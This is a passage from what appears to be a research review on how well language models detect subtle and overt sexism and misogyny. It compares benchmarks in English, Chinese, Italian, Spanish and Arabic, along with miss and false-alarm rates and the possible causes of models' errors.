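*BeyondGender* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared comments by tone. Annotators labelled about 21,000 English and Chinese comments as sexist or not. They then marked each sexist comment as hostile or mild (friendly or neutral in wording) and recorded whether it expressed misogyny (hatred of, contempt for or prejudice against women), misandry (the same towards men), both or neither. The researchers fine-tuned three encoders and prompted five chatbots with a few examples.

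In English, most of the chatbots missed mild misogyny more often than hostile misogyny. ChatGPT missed 9 per cent of the mild comments and 4 per cent of the hostile ones, and the Chinese model Baichuan missed 18 and 5 per cent. These gaps are uncertain because the published proportions fit a test set with only about 22 mild misogynistic comments. Baichuan's 18 per cent would then be four comments, with an interval of 7 to 39 per cent. Among the fine-tuned encoders, BERT showed no gap and DeBERTa missed slightly fewer of the mild comments.

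Mild misogyny is much more common in the Chinese data, where all six models missed it more often than they missed hostile misogyny. Luo and colleagues also report false positive rates for each tone, so we can calculate how well each model separates misogynistic from non-misogynistic text (d′) and its threshold for answering "misogynistic" (c).

| Model | Hostile missed | Mild missed | d′, hostile | d′, mild | c, hostile | c, mild |
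|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (fine-tuned) | 31% | 47% | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 20% | 32% | 0.82 | 0.77 | −0.43 | −0.08 |
| DeBERTa (fine-tuned) | 29% | 47% | 0.94 | 0.81 | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| ChatGPT | 7% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.48 | −1.08 | −0.60 |
| ChatGLM | 29% | 32% | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.52 | −0.35 |
| Baichuan | 10% | 14% | 0.20 | 0.00 | −1.18 | −1.08 |

The fine-tuned encoders distinguished misogyny from other comments almost as well when the tone was mild as when it was hostile. Their threshold was 0.3 to 0.4 higher for mild comments, which accounts for most of the extra misses. A hostile tone seems to push them towards the label "misogynistic", and a mild tone away from it, whether or not the comment is misogynistic. ChatGPT showed the same shift and was also worse at distinguishing misogyny from other comments when the tone was mild. ChatGLM and Baichuan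 were close to guessing on both tones, so their small gaps are not evidence that they handle subtlety well.

These numbers are imperfect evidence of dismissal, because the test is closer to naming a kind of sexism than to detecting sexism. Luo and colleagues scored misogyny only on comments that their annotators had already labelled sexist. A model that recognised a comment as sexist could still lose a point by deciding that it was not misogynistic, for example because the comment stated a stereotype without contempt.

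Tone is also separate from directness. A calm statement that women make poor leaders could count as mild even though it is explicit. BeyondGender supports the claim that polite sexism is easier to miss, which only partly overlaps with the claim about implicit sexism.

### Detecting, naming and explaining

Researchers test at least three abilities under headings such as "understanding implicit misogyny": detecting whether a text is sexist, naming the type of sexism (such as victim blaming or objectification) from a list, and explaining what the text implies.

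A model can succeed at one task and fail at another on the same sentence. *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights* (Muti, Emmery and colleagues, 2025) discusses a joke whose teller said hi to a feminist and now has a court date. A model could detect that the joke is misogynistic without being able to classify it. It could also pick "dismissal of feminism" from a list because the joke contains the word "feminist", and still miss the implication that feminists make false accusations of harassment. The researchers observed this last kind of error in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

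#### The nine-model audit

Muti and colleagues tested nine models on 500 English and 400 Italian texts, all implicitly misogynistic. Two of the models specialised in Italian and were tested only on the Italian texts. All the models except GPT-4o-mini were small, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each text, a model had to choose one or more of 13 "social dynamics", such as mocking, double standards or victim blaming, and mark the words that justified the choice.

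The scores were very low. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini had the best Macro-F1 in both languages, 0.13 in English and 0.22 in Italian, while random guessing scored about 0.08 and 0.07. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.05 in English, worse than guessing. Adding examples or the full annotation guidelines helped Qwen, whose best English score was 0.16, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores.

None of this shows that a model would label the texts as not misogynistic. Nobody asked the models that question, and the prompt was worded on the assumption that at least one of the 13 dynamics applied. The audit also had no openly misogynistic or harmless texts for comparison, so it can't measure a gap between how models handle subtle and open sexism.

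Some of the zeros are due to missing answers. Llama 2 scored 0.00, but Muti and colleagues could not extract an answer from 59 per cent of its English replies, largely because it refused to respond. They left out LLaMAntino, an Italian model, because 82 per cent of its replies were unusable. The task was also hard for people. Before the expert annotators discussed their differences, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.46 in English and 0.34 in Italian, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

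Muti and colleagues did find that models chose categories by word association. A model labeled a sentence containing "the next girl to reject me" as "rejection of feminism". An Italian sentence saying that women can't be blamed for being stupid was labeled "victim blaming", apparently because the Italian words for "blame" and "blaming" are related. These errors suggest shallow reading, but the models still classified both sentences as misogynistic.

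GPT-4o-mini did much better when it could explain a text in its own words. The researchers checked by hand, for 100 texts in each language, whether the model's explanation was correct and whether at least one of its categories was correct.

| GPT-4o-mini's answer | English texts | Italian texts |
|---|---|---|
| Category and explanation right | 57 | 46 |
| Only the category right | 7 | 15 |
| Only the explanation right | 19 | 16 |
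| Both wrong | 17 | 23 |

The model's explanations were right for 76 of the English texts, even though it scored 0.13 for naming in English. This comparison makes the explanations look somewhat better than they were, because many were so general that the researchers could not tell whether the model had found the offensive part. The model often failed completely on puns, sarcasm and Italian slang.

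#### The same model, asked yes or no

A later experiment shows how much detection and naming can differ. Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026), in *RAGing Against Misogyny*, asked Llama 3.1, the same small model, whether texts from the audit's two source collections were misogynistic. The model labelled 97 per cent of 2,344 English texts misogynistic. For 1,120 Italian comments, the figure was 84 per cent when the prompt was in Italian and 77 per cent when the prompt was in English.

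| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the type, Macro-F1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Answering "misogynistic", recall | 97% | 77–84% |

The model was better at naming types of misogyny in Italian but better at detecting misogyny in English, so its naming score doesn't predict whether it would label a text as not misogynistic.

Neither collection contains harmless texts, so Llama 3.1's high recall may reflect an ability to spot misogyny or just a tendency to label texts misogynistic. Crescenzi and colleagues also note that the English collection is less implicit than the Italian one, with more slurs and more jokes in the form "what's the difference between women and X?". This may partly explain the higher English score, though the difference in language could also contribute.

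EDOS was an earlier sign that detecting sexism differs from naming its type. The best Macro-F1 was 0.87 for deciding whether a comment was sexist, but 0.56 for choosing among eleven subcategories. The naming contests contained only sexist comments, so systems could not label any of them as not sexist. Systems often confused stereotypes (3.2) with descriptive attacks (2.1), which make similar claims about women in a more negative tone. This confusion doesn't matter to a moderator who only wants to know whether to look at a comment.

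#### Spanish videos

*Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect sexism and name its type. Its dataset, FineMuSe, contains 828 Spanish-language videos, 400 from TikTok and BitChute (a lightly moderated video site) and 428 from YouTube Shorts. Expert annotators watched the videos and decided whether each was sexist, then chose among four overlapping types of sexism. The models received a transcript, and some also received images from the video.

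On the TikTok and BitChute transcripts, Llama 3 70B answered the yes-or-no question correctly for 83 per cent of the videos and GPT-4o for 78 per cent. GPT-4o was better at naming the types of sexism, with a Macro-F1 of 0.62 compared with Llama's 0.40, so choosing a detector by that score would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

The scores for each type fit less well with the idea that models miss subtle sexism in particular. The table shows F1 for the two strongest models that received both text and images, with TikTok and BitChute before the slash and YouTube Shorts after it. The numbers of videos are inferred from the scores De Grazia and colleagues report for random guessing.

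| Type of sexism | Videos | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 109 / 111 | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.70 |
| Denial of inequality, rejection of feminism | 76 / 115 | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Discrimination by sexual orientation or gender identity | 30 / 60 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| Objectification | 7 / 12 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.50 |

Both models were good at identifying stereotypes and the denial of inequality, which are typical forms of implicit sexism. The models did worst on objectification, which EDOS classes as explicit when it is overtly sexual. This result is weak evidence, because it rests on about 19 videos and the experts barely agreed on them. In one team, their agreement on objectification was no better than chance. The models also tended to identify a stereotype in the speech but miss a sexualised image behind it, which is a failure to interpret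 images rather than subtle language.

At the yes-or-no step, Claude was given text and images and missed fewer than 5 per cent of the sexist videos from TikTok and BitChute and about 10 per cent of those from YouTube. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the same input, missed about 20 per cent and 30 per cent respectively. But De Grazia and colleagues had defined the four types of sexism in the prompt, so both models had been told that denying inequality counted as sexism, unlike a model given only a yes-or-no question.

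### Encoders and newer chatbots

The most recent comparison, *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), suggests that whether subtle sexism is harder than open sexism depends on the kind of model. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They chose the videos by topic instead of searching for slurs, so the sexism in the comments isn't limited to obvious abuse. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment.

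Fine-tuned Arabic encoders and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reached fairly similar Macro-F1 scores but made opposite mistakes. The encoders missed implicit sexism, benevolent sexism, and rules about how women should behave. This matches the EDOS results, which came from a different language and different annotators. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled too many comments sexist, including religious advice on modest dress.

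This finding makes it unlikely that GPT-5.6 Terra is generally reluctant to flag sexism, but a chatbot that flags too much can still miss some subtle cases. Benevolent sexism also isn't always the kind that a chatbot under-reports most. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), Claude flagged half as many hostile speeches as the annotators did, and 59 per cent as many benevolent ones.

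### Other explanations for the gap

The EDOS contest remains the clearest evidence that subtle sexism is harder for models, so it matters whether something other than subtlety could have caused its 5.4-point gap.

Casual slurs are one candidate because their wording is overt. They make up 182 of the 333 animosity comments in the test set, and excluding them leaves 245 implicit comments. If none of the 41 animosity misses involved a casual slur, the systems missed 23 per cent of these 245, almost three times the rate for explicit sexism. If all 41 did, the systems missed under 7 per cent, and the gap would disappear.

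The true figure is probably nearer the high end, because so many of the misses that Kirk and colleagues describe are compliments, jokes and irony. Chatbots may behave differently, since WizardLM and LLaMA-2 had opposite results on slurs.

Wrong labels could also create a gap. If annotators make more mistakes on subtle comments, even a perfect model will appear to miss more of them. Of the 100 errors that Kirk and colleagues inspected, 24 were mistakes in the labels, not the systems' answers. The paper's counts and percentages for the two kinds of label error contradict each other, so the number of comments wrongly labelled "sexist" could be 7 or 17. Depending on which is right, between 12 and 25 per cent of the apparent misses were correct answers.

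If the higher figure is right and all of those mistakes fell in the implicit categories, the miss rate for implicit sexism would drop to 8 per cent, the same as for explicit sexism. But this is a worst case. Kirk and colleagues say that annotators wrongly applied the label "sexist" to comments that insulted an individual woman in ways unrelated to gender, such as by calling her stupid. Most of those comments would fall under derogation, an explicit category, so removing them would widen the gap.

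The last problem is that newer models may have been trained on the answers, since anyone can download the EDOS comments, their labels and the individual annotators' judgments. *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025), a study of sexism detection by debating models, still uses the same 4,000 test comments, and Luo and colleagues took 4,800 of their comments from EDOS. The 2023 contestants did not have the test labels, so leaked answers can't explain the gap in their results. In a later model, memorised labels would raise recall on both subtle and open sexism and could hide a gap that shows up on new comments.

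De Grazia and colleagues collected their YouTube videos in April and May 2025, after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the model's training data can't have included the labels. It still judged 84 per cent of these videos correctly, compared with 86 per cent of the older videos from TikTok and BitChute.

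## Do models miss sexism, or see it where people do not?

Language models also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless text. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested three models that have long since been replaced, LLaMA-2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on implicit hate speech against many groups, not only women. The texts came from the datasets Latent Hatred, SBIC and ToxiGen. The researchers removed texts with profanities and kept equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones, so an unbiased model should call about half of them hateful.

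With most of the five prompts they tried, LLaMA-2 and Mixtral called far more than half of the texts in Latent Hatred and SBIC hateful. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually called slightly fewer than half hateful. Because the two classes are the same size, the false positive rate follows from the published precision and recall:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The table applies this to two of the prompts. Each cell gives the share of hateful texts that the model labeled hateful, then the share of harmless texts it labeled hateful.

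| Model and prompt | Latent Hatred | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, choose A (yes) or B (no) | >99% / 93% | 100% / 100% | 16% / 0% |
| Mixtral, yes or no with an explanation | 81% / 51% | 86% / 23% | 93% / 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, choose A or B | 76% / 32% | 84% / 13% | 97% / 0% |

With the first prompt, Mixtral labeled every text in SBIC hateful but missed five in six hateful texts in ToxiGen. A fixed preference for the letter A can't explain both results. Testing Mixtral with this prompt on only one dataset would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

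Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to mentions of sensitive groups and topics. The harmless texts in Latent Hatred and SBIC often contain such mentions, as in a news item about vandals who targeted the home of black women in Maryland, while those in ToxiGen are blander. This explanation is plausible, but they compared whole datasets, which also differ in difficulty, instead of adding a group or topic to the same text. Naming a group doesn't seem to be enough to cause a false alarm, since one of ToxiGen's harmless texts is about Muslim migration in the 19th century.

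The models' confidence was a poor indicator of these errors. Zhang and colleagues measured it by asking the models for a percentage, by checking how often repeated answers agreed, and by reading the probability the model gave to its answer word. Each measure stayed in much the same range however hard the dataset was. On Latent Hatred, LLaMA-2's answer probabilities were mostly above 90 per cent, although it was right only about two times in three. Answer probability was the best of the three measures at separating right answers from wrong ones, but given one of each from Latent Hatred, it was higher for the right one only 64 to 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A moderator who sent only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have missed many of the mistakes.

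Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested the role of topics more directly. Putting a topic cue in front of harmless comments changed how often models flagged them as toxic. About half of GPT-4o's false alarms contained no offensive term, so such terms can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked three models to imagine who had written each wrongly flagged comment and in what situation, the answers involved women more often than men. The models invented these situations after the fact, so this is only a hint that a mention of women makes a false alarm more likely.

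### Identical sentences, different models

Different models can score the same text very differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran nearly a million artificial hateful sentences through seven moderation systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The scales aren't equivalent, so the same score may mean different things in two systems. But a platform that switched between these two and kept its old cut-off would remove far more or far fewer comments.

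Models from 2026 still differ in how they treat statements about women. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of them with the same prompt and sentences, changing only the group named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about six other groups, by 8.3 percentage points, and DeepSeek Flash did so by 4.4 points. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two statements about women. The difference is not visible in the models' balanced accuracy, which was above 0.95 for all four.

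### Missed sexism in parliamentary speeches

Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed more than half of the sexist speeches in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*. The researchers used it to classify 6,531 House of Commons speeches from 1809 to 2004, found by searching for terms connected with women's suffrage. To check the model, two annotators labelled a random sample of 300 speeches for hostile and benevolent sexism and settled their disagreements by discussion. The annotators and Claude could also read up to five speeches on either side of each speech.

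The annotators found sexism in 66 of the 300 speeches, and Claude found it in 39. Claude's precision was between 0.77 and 0.86, but its recall was only 0.43 to 0.46. The study doesn't report which recall belongs to which type of sexism, but readers can work it out from the published counts, precision and agreement scores. The figures for benevolent sexism are slightly inconsistent, so the table gives a range.

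| Type of sexism | Speeches flagged by annotators | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by both | Claude's recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 28 | 14 | 12 | 43% | 27–61% |
| Benevolent | 54 | 32 | 23–25 | 43–46% | 30–59% |
| Either | 66 | 39 | 30 | 45% | 34–57% |

Claude therefore missed hostile sexism about as often as benevolent sexism, although the researchers suggest the benevolent kind was harder to detect. If a kind tone were the main reason for the misses, Claude should have caught many more of the hostile speeches.

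However, this is only weak evidence against an explanation based on tone. The intervals are too wide to rule out a difference of 20 points, and the two groups overlap heavily, since 16 of the 28 hostile speeches were also benevolent. The benevolent speeches were not especially warm either. A sentiment classifier rated as negative 77 per cent of the speeches that Claude had flagged as benevolent, compared with 87 per cent of the hostile ones.

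Other models didn't all follow the same pattern. The researchers gave three of them the same prompts and measured their agreement with the annotators' final labels (Cohen's kappa). GPT-5 had similar agreement on hostile sexism (0.51) and benevolent sexism (0.47). DeepSeek V3 had the highest agreement of the four models on hostile sexism (0.64) and the lowest on benevolent sexism (0.25). DeepSeek seemed to have difficulty with benevolent sexism, but kappa doesn't show whether it flagged too many speeches or too few.

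#### How the instructions made misses more likely

The prompt limited which speeches Claude could flag as sexist. Claude first had to decide whether a speech was relevant to women's political rights, and it assessed only relevant speeches for sexism. It could flag a speech only if the sexism fitted one of six listed subtypes, three hostile and three benevolent, and it had to support each flag with an exact quotation. The definition of benevolent sexism was also narrow, covering idealised views of women only when the speaker used them to justify restricting women's roles.

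The relevance step may account for a third of Claude's misses. The annotators considered 139 of the 300 speeches relevant, including all 66 sexist ones. Claude's published precision and recall for irrelevant speeches imply that it discarded about 25 of those 139 before checking for sexism. If sexism was as common in these 25 as in relevant speeches generally, about 12 of Claude's 36 misses came from this step, and its recall on the speeches it did check for sexism was about 56 per cent, compared with 45 per cent overall.

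One speech that certainly failed at this step was from 1913, when a Mr Goldman objected to a bill that covered both voter registration and the franchise. Claude treated his objection as procedural and marked the speech irrelevant, but the annotators read it as a delaying tactic and labelled it hostile.

Claude also took some sarcasm literally. In a 1933 debate about votes for women in India, Sir H. Croft said that a female MP would be content, he believed, with one vote for every woman. The annotators took him to be insinuating that she would really want more than one. Claude read the remark as support for women's suffrage and found no sexism in it. Neither example is clear-cut, and before their discussion the two annotators agreed only weakly on what was sexist (kappa = 0.34).

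The misses affect the study's historical findings. Across all the speeches, Claude found sexism in 21 per cent of those that supported women's political rights and 54 per cent of those that opposed them. In the sample of 300, the annotators found it in 38 and 77 per cent, respectively. Both found sexism more often in opponents' speeches, but Claude's figures probably understate how common it was on both sides.

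### Over-flagging in Arabic comments

GPT-5.6 Terra's overall score in Bazaid and Zubiaga's test on Arabic YouTube comments hardly reflects its over-flagging. Its Macro-F1 was 0.799 on the 1,347 test comments across the three dialects, compared with 0.771 for AraBERT, an Arabic encoder fine-tuned on other comments from the same dataset. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is 0.003 to 0.053, so GPT-5.6 Terra may have been only trivially better.

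GPT-5.6 Terra caught 89 per cent of the sexist comments and wrongly flagged about 27 per cent of the non-sexist ones. AraBERT caught about 73 per cent and wrongly flagged about 16 per cent, based on calculations from its other published scores.

False positives made up 71 to 86 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, depending on the test set. For the encoders, AraBERT and a similar model called MARBERT, the share was 42 to 58 per cent, so they made roughly as many false positives as misses. Bazaid and Zubiaga therefore slightly oversimplify when they describe the two kinds of model as erring in opposite directions. The encoders look prone to missing sexism mainly in comparison with GPT-5.6 Terra and on comments that every annotator considered sexist.

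#### Results by annotator agreement

Each comment's label is the one that most of its three annotators chose. The next table shows how often the models answered "sexist", grouped by how many annotators had given that answer. The figures marked "about" are estimates from the overall error rates, and the ranges cover different encoders, prompts or dialects.

| Annotators who answered "sexist" | Encoders | GPT-5.6 Terra |
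|---|---|---|
| None | 12–14% | 18–23% |
| One of three | about 25–30% | 51–59% |
| Two of three | 44–69% | about 80% |
| All three | 78–80% | 93% |

When only one of the three annotators considered a comment sexist, GPT-5.6 Terra usually labeled it sexist too. Macro-F1 counts this as an error, even though one annotator agreed with the label. But the model also flagged about a fifth of the comments that no annotator considered sexist, so its false alarms weren't confined to borderline cases. The encoders missed about a fifth of the comments that all three annotators called sexist.

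How much GPT-5.6 Terra over-flagged also depends on which annotator it is compared with. Two of the three Moroccan annotators labelled 53 to 54 per cent of the test comments sexist, and the third labelled 35 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the first two on 83 to 85 per cent of the comments and with the third on 73 per cent.

Four smaller models built for Arabic flagged even more of the comments that no annotator considered sexist, between 27 and 52 per cent. One of them, Jais-2, labelled fewer Saudi comments sexist than the annotators did (0.73 times as many), but more Egyptian comments.

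#### What the models got wrong

Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 errors into categories. The largest were 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist and both encoders got right, and 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught and both encoders missed.

| False alarms by GPT-5.6 Terra only | Number | Misses by the encoders only | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious advice or rules about modesty | 35 | Sexist generalisation inside a longer comment | 21 |
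| Neutral debate about roles, money or law | 22 | Prescriptive or benevolent view of gender roles | 20 |
| Attack on one specific woman | 12 | Victim blaming | 9 |
| Derogatory generalisation about women | 8 | Sarcasm, metaphor or an insult to one woman | 9 |
| Replies that argue against sexism | 5 | Policing of women's modesty | 8 |
| Other | 7 | Other | 6 |

A typical false alarm was a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women rather than a choice. All three annotators considered it not sexist, as they did 23 of the 35 comments about religion or modesty. Typical misses by the encoders were a comment that a wife's duty is to obey and raise the children, and a pharmacist's comment that spinsters and divorced women take most psychiatric medication.

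The annotators accepted much religious advice about dress but labeled comments sexist when they policed women's modesty. Neither kind of model reproduced that distinction well. GPT-5.6 Terra labeled some of the advice sexist as well as the policing, while the encoders treated both as not sexist in some cases.

These counts can't show which kinds of comment are hardest, because only one person sorted the comments and looked only at errors. The 35 religious comments could be a large or a small share of all the religious comments in the test. Bazaid and Zubiaga say they can't tell whether the model was biased against religious content or reflected a different understanding of gender norms from the annotators'.

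#### Did the annotators' definition help?

GPT-5.6 Terra might have flagged too much text as sexist because it applied a broader definition of sexism than the annotators did. To test this, Bazaid and Zubiaga ran the model with the annotators' own definition, which covers only sexism against women, and with a gender-neutral one, which covers anyone demeaned, stereotyped, objectified or discriminated against because of their gender. They ran each with and without 24 labelled examples in the prompt.

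| Definition and examples | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-neutral, no examples | 88% | 270 |
| Annotators' definition, no examples | 89% | 235 |
| Gender-neutral, 24 examples | 90% | 238 |
| Annotators' definition, 24 examples | 89% | 206 |

The annotators' definition cut false positives by about 13 per cent and barely changed recall. The examples helped about as much, and the two together cut false positives by nearly a quarter.

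Much of the benefit of the annotators' definition came from comments criticising men. These made up 22 of the 115 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged with the gender-neutral definition, but only one of 89 with the annotators' definition. Some of those 22 may have been sexist towards men, so the model could have been right by the gender-neutral definition. The annotators' definition reduced false positives by about a quarter in the Moroccan dialect but did not reduce them in the Saudi dialect.

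The annotators' guidelines also described five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, and contrasted similar sexist and non-sexist sentences. GPT-5.6 Terra's prompt still left these out, so the model might have avoided some of the 206 remaining false positives if it had been given the full guidelines.

Bazaid and Zubiaga's sampling method may also have inflated the false positive rate. They used another language model, Llama 3.1, to find likely sexist comments. Comments that it labelled sexist made up 42 per cent of the sample, compared with 17 per cent of everything collected. The sample therefore contains an unusually large number of harmless comments that Llama had mislabelled as sexist. If GPT-5.6 Terra tends to mislabel the same comments, its false positive rate would be lower on YouTube as a whole.

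### Why did the two 2026 tests give opposite results?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed most of the sexism in one test, and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much as sexist in the other. The tests have so little in common that the contrast can't be attributed to the models alone.

| | Parliamentary speeches | Arabic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Language | English | Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic |
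| Length | Median of 890 words | Nearly all under 256 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Period | 1809–2004 | Comments collected in 2026 |
| Context | Up to ten neighbouring speeches | None |
| Prompt | Relevance check, then a subtype and a quotation | Definition, 24 examples, yes or no |
| Final label | Discussion between two annotators | Majority of three annotators |
| Share labelled sexist | 22% | 42% |
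| Recall | 45% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 27% |

The models separated sexist from non-sexist texts about equally well, with a d′ of 1.7 for Claude and 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Their thresholds for labelling a text sexist were far apart, at 0.9 for Claude and −0.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. These thresholds aren't strictly comparable because the tests used different texts, but a gap this large suggests that the models differed more in how readily they labelled a text sexist than in how well they recognised sexism.

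The prompts are an obvious possible explanation for the difference, since one set several conditions for flagging a text and the other asked for a plain yes or no. But neither study tried the other's type of prompt. Bazaid and Zubiaga did vary the definition, which changed the number of false positives by only 13 per cent, but their two definitions were much closer to each other than either was to the parliamentary prompt.

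The models themselves could also be responsible. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, agreed with the annotators of the speeches about as well as Claude did when given the same prompts. This doesn't rule out a difference between models, because the study reports only kappa for GPT-5, and a model that misses many sexist speeches can have the same kappa as one that flags too many. No version of Claude took part in the Arabic test.

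Length may matter because a single sexist sentence is easier to overlook in a long speech. The Arabic encoders most often missed generalisations inside longer comments, which fits this idea, although GPT-5.6 Terra flagged those same comments as sexist. The effects of language and period can't be separated from those of the other factors, because each study covers only one kind of material. For example, a model might label a remark from 1912 as not sexist because it was normal for its time, but nobody tested this by giving Claude the same remarks with a modern date.

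Two other differences probably explain less. Sexism was about twice as common in the Arabic test, and the labelled examples in the prompt reflected that, which could have made GPT-5.6 Terra more likely to flag comments as sexist. But without any examples, the model flagged even more of the harmless comments, about 30 per cent.

Under the majority rule, a comment with only one "sexist" vote was also labelled non-sexist, whereas two annotators who disagreed could settle on a sexist label after discussion. If one vote had been enough in the Arabic test, GPT-5.6 Terra's recall would have been about 80 per cent and its false positive rate about 20 per cent, still five times Claude's false positive rate on the speeches.

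## What makes a model read a subtle sexist statement as harmless?

A model may label a subtly sexist remark as harmless because it relies on slurs and the remark contains none, because it treats a friendly tone as a sign of harmlessness, or because it fails to infer what the speaker left unsaid. It may also lack the surrounding conversation, or infer the meaning correctly but not classify it as sexism. The strongest evidence for any of these causes comes from experiments that change one thing and keep the comments and the model the same. Comparisons between different comments are weaker evidence because the comments usually differ in more than one way.

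### What the reader has to add

One of Kirk and colleagues' examples of a backhanded compliment describes women as delicate flowers who need to be cherished. It contains no insult, and its tone is affectionate. To see the sexism, a reader has to work through several steps:

1. The remark compares women to delicate flowers, which are easily damaged and rely on a gardener.
2. It makes the comparison for all women, and not for men.
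3. The word "need" turns affection into dependence, since it implies that women would come to harm if nobody looked after them.
4. The reader supplies the premise that adult women are too weak to look after themselves.
5. Given that premise, it seems to follow that other people, usually men, should protect women and keep them away from hard or risky work.
6. The remark therefore treats women as less capable because of their gender, which makes it sexist.

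Someone could use the same words about newborn babies without demeaning them, because babies do depend on others. The sexism lies in an unstated premise about women.

An argument with an unstated proposition is called an enthymeme, a term that *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) traces to Aristotle. According to research reviewed in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), speakers often leave their weakest reasons unstated. Readers who supply the missing reason may then take it for their own idea and believe it more readily. This theory is about people, but it helps explain why a sexist premise can go unnoticed in the texts that models learn from.

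Each proposed cause would interrupt these steps at a different point. A model that relies on slurs to detect sexism would not begin them, and a model that cannot supply the premise would stop at step 3. A model with a narrow definition of sexism would reach step 5 but reject step 6. Context could change the answer, for instance if the writer had quoted the line to mock it.

### Slurs and other surface cues

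A model may learn to associate sexism with particular words because those words often appear in texts that people call sexist. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) describes this as a common weakness of detection systems, which catch overt sexism by its vocabulary and miss subtler forms.

If that were the main cause, models should do much better on casual gendered slurs than on the rest of EDOS-implicit. Guo and colleagues published accuracies for each subcategory, so this can be checked for all eight models.

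| Model | Recall on the 910 casual slurs | Recall on the other 1,230 comments |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM | 55% | 30% |
| GPT4ALL-j | 61% | 47% |
| Vicuna | 77% | 63% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 75% | 67% |
| Falcon | 51% | 49% |
| Zephyr | 81% | 79% |
| Mistral | 80% | 82% |
| LLaMA-2 | 59% | 67% |

Four models did clearly better when a comment contained a slur, three did about equally well either way, and LLaMA-2 did worse. Reliance on slurs could therefore explain some of the misses by some models, but not all chatbots rely on them.

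Even for those four models, the evidence is only suggestive, because the slur comments were also clearer to people. Annotators disagreed on 31 per cent of them, compared with 50 to 73 per cent in the other subcategories. A direct test would remove the slur, or replace it with a neutral word, and ask the model to label the comment again. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) suggests that GPT-4 would have given an anti-Muslim sentence a lower hate score without its slur.

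Another approach is to compare posts that use the same slur with different meanings. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, including a common insult for women. Annotators from the affected communities had labeled each use of a slur as either derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that it expressed pride or friendship. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged all of the reclaimed posts and nearly all of the derogatory ones. A system that reacted only to the word would do the same, although WildGuard's developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

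OpenAI's moderation model made the opposite mistake and gave many derogatory posts a hate score close to zero, even though they contained the gendered insult.

Overt wording also seems to affect whether models refuse to respond. *Covert Bias* (Aldayel, Alokaili and Alahmadi, 2024) tested how versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral responded to opinions about women and religion. The models tended to refuse less often when the opinion was implicit. This fits the idea that safety training makes models react partly to surface wording, but the explicit and implicit opinions were different texts, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

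### Friendly tone

A compliment could lead a model to read a sexist statement as harmless because kind words rarely accompany abuse, but the results so far are mixed. In the Chinese part of BeyondGender, a mild tone made the fine-tuned encoders less likely to label a comment misogynistic. In the parliamentary speeches, however, Claude missed hostile sexism about as often as benevolent sexism.

Guo and colleagues' data show no sign that praise made sexism harder for models to detect. If it did, models should have had lower recall on backhanded compliments than on plain statements of gender stereotypes. Five of the eight models did, but three had higher recall, and the average difference was only 0.1 percentage points. The comparison is imprecise because all eight models judged the same 91 compliments, and some of those may have been sarcastic rather than warm.

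To isolate the effect of tone, a researcher would write the same claim in warm, neutral and hostile versions. The closest test is by Jung and colleagues, who used GPT-5 to reword every questionnaire item without changing its meaning and then corrected the results by hand. They compared how often models and 150 people in the United States kept the same answer after the rewording. The models were about as consistent as people on the sexism items. Some models fell below the human range, but only on a racism questionnaire.

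Some paraphrases therefore leave models' answers unchanged. But Jung and colleagues didn't try to make the items kinder or harsher, and they asked the models whether they agreed with a statement, not whether it was sexist.

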